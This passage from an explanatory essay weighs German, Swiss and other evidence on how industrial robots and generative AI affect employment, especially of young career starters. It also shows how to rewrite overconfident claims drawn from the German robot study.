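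A month later, the ifo Institute, a Munich economic research institute, reached a less reassuring conclusion. Its *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) introduced an indicator that tracks employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. The indicator shows employment of career starters falling in highly exposed occupations while total employment remains stable. This is compatible with IAB's results if the effect is concentrated among people in their first job, because a group that spans ages 20 to 29 would dilute it.

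Employers rarely blame AI for not hiring beginners. In a survey by ifo and the job platform Stepstone, 29 percent of German human resources managers were not hiring any career starters. Only 4 percent of those managers, or about 1 percent of all managers surveyed, gave AI and automation as a reason, according to ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026). The figure leaves out firms that still hire beginners but fewer of them, and a manager may not know how far AI contributed to a tighter budget. Still, the survey suggests that AI is not the main reason German firms stop hiring beginners altogether.

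The Swiss evidence points to a larger effect. In *KI und der Schweizer Arbeitsmarkt*, Kläui and Siegenthaler (2025) adapted the American payroll researchers' approach to the official register of unemployed job seekers and to nearly all online job advertisements in Switzerland. They compared the third of occupations most exposed to AI with the third least exposed. By the year to August 2025, the number of unemployed people aged 20 to 49 had risen about 27 percent more in the most exposed group, with a somewhat smaller difference among people over 50. Job advertisements in the most exposed group had fallen by 38 percent relative to the least exposed.

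Unemployment in the two groups had followed similar paths for 12 years before ChatGPT, which strengthens the case for AI as a cause. The advertisements are weaker evidence, because a gap had already opened in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The comparison measures only differences between occupations. Total Swiss employment grew by 7.4 percent between 2020 and 2025, and Kläui and Siegenthaler note that AI may have contributed to that growth.

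Swiss employers can dismiss staff more easily than employers in most of Europe, so this is another case where the young fared worse without strict dismissal rules. Kläui and Siegenthaler's simpler explanation is that younger people are more likely to be looking for a job when openings disappear. Older workers face the shortage only if they lose their jobs. But the younger group includes people up to age 49, so the study provides little evidence about entrants in particular.

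The same mechanism operates in ordinary downturns. In *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, an analysis for the European Central Bank, Chaloupka and Dias da Silva (2026) point out that since 2023 the euro area's labor market has weakened more for young workers than for others. A fall in youth employment in a European country is therefore weak evidence of an AI effect unless researchers account for the state of the economy. It is even weaker evidence that labor protections caused the fall.

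South Korea's central bank also makes the institutional argument. It argues that rigid wages and adjustment that favors senior staff make the harm from AI fall mainly on new entrants. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, adopt this view as background to interviews with eight aspiring software engineers and six senior ones. The interviews cover how beginners acquire skills and don't test whether Korean institutions caused the fall in hiring.

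### What follows for policy

People can draw at least three different policies from the institutional claim, and the evidence separates them only in part.

One option is to keep job protections and pay for retraining. Supporters can point out that workers who stayed with their employer did well in the robot study, and that most of the extra retention involved a new occupation. But the study didn't evaluate any training program, so it can't show whether public funding would have led to more successful moves. Protection at the original plant also had no visible benefit for incumbents who had already left. They had the largest losses, and retraining that workers can use only with their current employer would miss them.

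Another option is to help entrants directly, for instance with subsidized first jobs or more training places. The case for this doesn't depend on the institutional claim, since beginners may need help whether dismissal rules, AI or a recession is keeping firms from hiring them. But the best kind of help depends on the cause. A temporary hiring subsidy suits a recession, while a lasting fall in demand for beginners in some occupations would call for different training. IAB's results suggest that the recession was the main cause in Germany up to 2025. A government could also retrain incumbents, since nothing in the evidence forces a choice between the two.

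The third is to loosen dismissal rules. The reasoning is coherent, because an employer who can't easily reverse a hiring decision may hesitate to make it. But the robot study is a poor source for this argument. By its estimates, entrants lost less in regions where incumbents had more protection, and workers who had to leave their employer lost a good deal of income. The fall in junior employment in the United States also suggests that easy dismissal wouldn't be enough to keep entry-level jobs open. But none of these results measures what would happen if Germany changed its law, so they can't show that looser rules would fail.

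A better test would compare employers that use the same technology under different rules. Germany allows this comparison because its dismissal protection generally doesn't cover establishments with ten or fewer employees. If protection shifts displacement by AI onto beginners, junior hiring should fall more just above that threshold than just below it, among firms with similar AI use.

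## Deciding how far a robot result applies to AI

The German robot study covers one technology in one country over 20 years. Before applying its results to AI, a reader can check whether AI takes over the same tasks as robots, whether the jobs that made up for the losses would grow again, whether conditions specific to Germany produced those jobs, how fast each technology spreads, and whether researchers can measure the two in the same way.

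### Tasks

Robots mostly took over routine work, meaning tasks that follow fixed rules, such as feeding a press or repeatedly welding the same joint. For each robot, Dauth and colleagues estimate a loss of 2.3 manufacturing jobs in the occupations with the most routine tasks and a gain of 0.6 in other manufacturing occupations. The loss is about 1.6 times its shift-share standard error, and the gain is only 0.9 times its standard error. Workers who stayed at their plant also tended to move toward abstract tasks, such as analysis, planning and advising.

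Generative AI does abstract tasks too. A machine operator whose work a robot took over in 2005 could move into production planning. If AI now does part of that work, the plant has less of it to offer.

The closest comparison of AI and robots is *AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation*, by Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler (2024). They searched about 7 million European patent documents from 1990 to 2018 for inventions that involve AI or robots, and estimated which industries were likely to use each invention. They treated an industry as more exposed to either technology as the relevant patents accumulated. They then compared exposure with the tasks that 37,415 German workers reported in surveys in 2006, 2012 and 2018, and with social security records of workers' careers up to 2021.

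The table shows what went along with an increase in exposure of one standard deviation. The career results cover five-year periods.

| | AI | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks as a share of a worker's tasks | about +1 point | −0.9 points |
| Abstract tasks as a share of a worker's tasks | about −1 point | little change |
| Days in employment | about −0.5% | no clear change |
| Probability of changing employer | +1.4 points (standard error 0.5) | −1.8 points (standard error 0.4) |

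Most of the fall in abstract tasks was in gathering and documenting information. The rise in routine tasks was in monitoring machines and technical processes, usually with a computer. These changes happened mainly within occupations. The robot study would have missed such changes, because Dauth and colleagues gave each occupation a fixed mix of tasks from a 1991 survey and could observe only moves between occupations.

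The figures on changing employer matter most when applying the robot study to AI. Workers exposed to robots were more likely to stay with their employer, as Dauth and colleagues also found, whereas AI was associated with more departures. The departures weren't necessarily layoffs, since about as many people moved to better-paying firms as to worse-paying ones. But they are a reason not to assume that firms will keep and reassign workers whose tasks AI takes over.

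The general idea that workers shift to tasks the machine can't do may still apply to AI. University graduates in industries more exposed to AI did less information gathering and more teaching and training, and those who stayed in their jobs earned about 1.5 percent more over five years. Workers without a degree did not make the same shift, and their earnings fell by about 2.5 percent.

Nearly all of this evidence predates generative AI. The patents end four years before ChatGPT came out and cover technologies such as image recognition. Exposure is highest in industries such as computer and electronics manufacturing. Gathmann and colleagues show that AI and robots can have opposite effects on the same labor market, but their estimates don't measure the effect of current AI systems, which can also do some of the teaching and advising that graduates moved into.

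### Where the new jobs appeared

Business services supplied 88 percent of the robot study's job gain outside manufacturing. The table divides the gain among sectors, in percent for each extra robot per 1,000 workers:

| Sector | Contribution to the gain | Shift-share standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Business services | +0.638 | 0.366 |
| Consumer services | +0.051 | 0.053 |
| Public sector | +0.031 | 0.055 |
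| Agriculture and mining | +0.020 | 0.027 |
| Construction | −0.022 | 0.033 |

A region with 70,000 jobs outside manufacturing would gain about 1,570 more of them if its robot exposure rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile. About 1,390 of the added jobs would be in business services, but the estimate for business services is about 1.7 times its standard error, so their exact share of the gain is uncertain.

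Business services include office work that generative AI can do, such as programming. This suggests that AI could reduce employment in the sector that grew when robots reduced manufacturing employment. Dauth and colleagues don't discuss which services AI could perform, so this is an inference from the breakdown. Adoption figures give it some support. *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI* ("One in four establishments now uses generative AI"), by Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), reports a 2025 survey of about 15,000 German establishments. In that survey, 37 percent of establishments in business services and 59 percent in information and communication used generative AI, compared with 21 percent in manufacturing.

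The inference is limited because business services also include cleaning and security, where a text generator can replace little of the work. AI may also create demand for work that complements it, as robots seem to have done. People have to build the data centers, prepare company data and adapt the software, and cheaper services may attract more customers.

*Künstliche Intelligenz* (Zika, Hassemer and colleagues, 2025), a 15-year scenario for the German economy, allows for both effects. It projects about 120,000 fewer jobs in business support services and about 110,000 more in IT and information services than in a future without the extra AI. Total employment ends up about the same, although some 1.6 million jobs appear or disappear along the way. The robot study counts IT among business services, so on its broader definition these two changes would nearly cancel out.

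These results depend on the scenario's assumptions rather than on observed data. For instance, the scenario assumes that firms will develop new AI-based lines of business, which accounts for much of the job growth toward the end of the period. Zika and colleagues show that a balanced outcome is possible under plausible assumptions, but their scenario can't confirm that AI will repeat the robot pattern. The scenario covers only AI, so a writer who cites it as confirmation is also adding the comparison with robots.

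### The car industry

Even among robots, the gain in service jobs may have depended on which industry installed them. Dauth and colleagues estimated the effects of robots in the car industry separately from those of all other robots. The table gives the percentage change in jobs for each extra robot per 1,000 workers, with shift-share standard errors in parentheses.

| | Manufacturing | Other sectors | All sectors |
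|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in the car industry | −0.437 (0.332) | +0.715 (0.452) | +0.083 (0.232) |
| Robots in other industries | −0.473 (0.535) | +0.074 (0.295) | −0.094 (0.215) |

The estimated manufacturing job losses are about the same for car-industry robots as for other robots, but nearly all the job growth in other sectors was associated with car-industry robots. Dauth and colleagues suggest that productivity gains were especially large in car making and that exports added to them. A plant that sells mainly to German customers has less room to expand when its costs fall.

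Chance could explain the gap of 0.64 between the two service estimates, since its standard error is about 0.54 if their errors are independent. The estimate for robots outside the car industry, plus or minus two standard errors, ranges from −0.52 to +0.66, so the table does not prove that those robots created no service jobs.

If exports did drive the gain, AI could produce a similar gain in firms that sell abroad. Friedrich and Kagerl found that exporters were more likely than other German establishments to use generative AI, even after controlling for size, age and industry.

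Germany had a lead in robots that it doesn't have in AI. Between 1994 and 2014 it used far more robots per worker than the United States or the rest of Europe, so its factories could lower their costs before many foreign rivals did. Friedrich and Kagerl cite a European Investment Bank survey in which German firms were about as likely to use generative AI as American firms, and less likely than Danish and Dutch ones. When competitors adopt a technology at the same time, none of them gains much of an advantage in export markets. The car industry's experience with robots is therefore a doubtful guide to the effects of AI, although a technology that lowers prices everywhere could still raise total demand.

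### Speed

For the period up to 2007, Dauth and colleagues got a manufacturing estimate of −0.133 with a standard error of 0.270. The estimate for other sectors was +0.399, about twice its standard error. An economist looking at these numbers in 2007 could have concluded that robots created service jobs and did little harm to factory jobs.

The 2007 estimate is too imprecise to show that the losses came late. It is compatible with both the full 20-year loss of 0.47 percent and a gain of about 0.4 percent. An unclear early result can therefore settle little, even after 13 years.

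Most research on generative AI covers less than four years, and German firms had barely begun to use it at the start of that period. According to Friedrich and Kagerl, 5 percent of establishments used it in 2023. In 2025, 24 percent did, and they employed nearly 40 percent of all employees covered by social security, though many of those employees may not have used it themselves.

Other surveys give different levels of AI use for 2025. Germany's federal institute for vocational training (BIBB, 2026) found that 31 percent of establishments used some form of AI and 27 percent used generative AI. *KI in der Ausbildung* (2026), from the Cologne economic institute IW, reports that 49.6 percent of human resources managers at 866 companies said their company used AI. The surveys differ in whom they asked and what they count as AI, so combining them into a trend would be misleading.

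Many establishments also used generative AI only in limited ways. Among those using it in Friedrich and Kagerl's survey, 90 percent used generally available tools, 16 percent had bought models and trained them further on their own data, and only 45 percent had spent money on the technology in the previous business year. So about 11 percent of all German establishments had spent money on it.

Unsurprisingly, then, Böckler Impuls (2026), a newsletter from the trade unions' research foundation, reports that the overwhelming majority of works councils had seen no negative effect of AI on staff numbers. In the private sector, the share expecting AI to cut jobs fell from 8 percent in 2023 to 5.5 percent in 2025, while 12.5 percent thought it would create them. These answers are evidence against large layoffs up to 2025. They provide little information about what happens once firms use AI more intensively,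 or about applicants who were never hired.

Adoption has grown and the technology has improved since those surveys. AI agents, which carry out work in many steps with little supervision, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Findings about the chatbots of 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of systems that can take over whole assignments.

Speed matters because slow change lets a firm shrink without dismissing anyone. Suppose a plant has 1,000 workers, evenly spread over 40-year careers, so that 25 retire each year. If a machine makes 200 jobs unnecessary over 20 years, the plant needs to lose 10 jobs a year and can still hire 15 beginners a year. If this happens within three years instead, only 75 people retire in that time, so even if the plant hires nobody, another 125 workers have to move to new tasks, resign or lose their jobs.

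Young people also need time to adapt their education to changes in the demand for skills. In the robot study, the share of young workers with a university degree rose where exposure to robots was higher, but a degree takes at least three years. Someone who began a three-year apprenticeship in September 2022 chose it before ChatGPT existed and finished when about a quarter of German establishments were using generative AI. If demand changes again during their training, a choice that was sensible when they made it may no longer be so by the time they finish.

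Buying a chatbot subscription is quick, but reorganizing a company around AI may take as long as reorganizing a factory around robots. If that reorganization stays slow, the robot timescale could be about right for AI. The spread of basic tools can't show whether that timescale applies, and anyone who forecasts 20 years of gradual adjustment needs evidence that it will be that slow.

### Finding a comparison group

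The robot study's method works because robots were spread very unevenly across industries. The car industry added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers, while many other industries added almost none. Regions with little robot-using industry give at least a rough idea of what would have happened elsewhere without robots.

AI is harder to study in this way because every region has office workers. Suppose they make up 30 percent of jobs in one region and 27 percent in another, and AI eliminates a tenth of all office jobs. The first region loses 3 percent of its jobs and the second 2.7 percent. In principle, a researcher could calculate the true effect on office work from this 0.3-point difference. But if a new hospital adds 0.3 percent to employment in the first region, both regions show a net loss of 2.7 percent, and AI appears to have had no effect.

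Like the robot study, such a comparison misses any effect that is the same everywhere, for instance when a national company closes call centers in both regions. This weakness matters more for a technology that reaches most of the economy.

Workplaces without AI are also difficult to find. Friedrich and Kagerl cite a survey in which 31 percent of workers in Germany used AI for their job in 2025, and they point out that some do so without their employer's knowledge. Workers could not do this with an industrial robot. If AI is in use at firms that report none, comparing them with firms that report using it will tend to understate its effect.

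Researchers can still measure AI's effect on jobs by comparing occupations, firms or age groups instead of regions, as those who study junior hiring in the United States have done. But their estimates measure something different from the German regional ones, so a writer shouldn't compare the two as if they were on the same scale.

### What changes at the level of the plant

The unit of comparison matters, as research on individual German plants shows. *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age* (Deng, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared 116 manufacturing plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with plants that had none. Total employment at the plants that installed robots rose by about 5 percent relative to the others. Employment of young workers rose by 11 percent around the time of adoption and was 13 percent higher a year later. No age group or occupational group lost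 jobs overall, although turnover rose among workers in simple manual jobs.

This seems to contradict the robot study, in which regions with more exposure to robots had fewer young people entering manufacturing. Deng and colleagues suggest that both findings can be true if the plants without robots hired fewer young workers. A plant with robots might take orders from a competitor without them and grow, while the competitor stops hiring. In their data, the number of young workers did fall at plants without robots.

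That decline only weakly supports the explanation. Deng and colleagues argue that the adopters were too few to affect other plants much by poaching their workers. If so, these 116 plants were probably also too few to take enough business from the others to explain the fall in young workers. Established robot users could have taken that much business, but the study excludes plants that already had robots in 2014, and those plants would include many of the heavy users behind the earlier regional results.

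The gains at adopting plants are uncertain too. Employment of young workers there was already rising relative to other plants before the robots arrived. Growing demand may lead a firm both to buy robots and to hire people, so Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for total employment may be too high. They also observe most plants for only a short time after adoption.

The plant results are a reason not to treat effects at firms that adopt AI as effects on the whole labor market. They also weaken the analogy between robots and AI, because German plants that adopted robots took on more young workers, whereas US firms that adopted generative AI hired fewer juniors. The countries, periods and methods all differ, so this isn't a clean test. Even so, citing the German study as evidence that firms stop hiring young people when they automate conflicts with the available plant-level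 evidence on German robots.

### Rewriting an overconfident sentence

Suppose an article on AI contains this sentence:

> German research proves that automation creates as many jobs as it destroys, so AI will simply move young people into new service jobs.

"Automation" should be "industrial robots", the only technology whose effects the study measured. "Proves" and "as many" are too strong, because the estimate for total employment is compatible with a net loss or a net gain. The young people in the study started their careers in services rather than moving there from factory jobs. The largest problem is the word "so", because the conclusion depends on the assumption that services will grow again even when the new technology can do some of the work in them.

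A version that the evidence supports is longer:

In Germany between 1994 and 2014, regions with more exposure to industrial robots tended to have fewer manufacturing jobs and more service jobs, with no clear effect on total employment. AI may also create some jobs while replacing others. But it can do some of the office work that grew in those regions, so the robot result can't show whether new jobs would again offset the losses.

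A pessimistic writer can make the same mistake, for example by claiming that "robots shut young Germans out of factories, and AI will now shut them out of offices." The evidence supports only something like this:

Where robot exposure was higher, fewer young Germans started work in manufacturing and more started in services. If AI reduces entry-level office work, it is not yet clear which jobs would grow instead.
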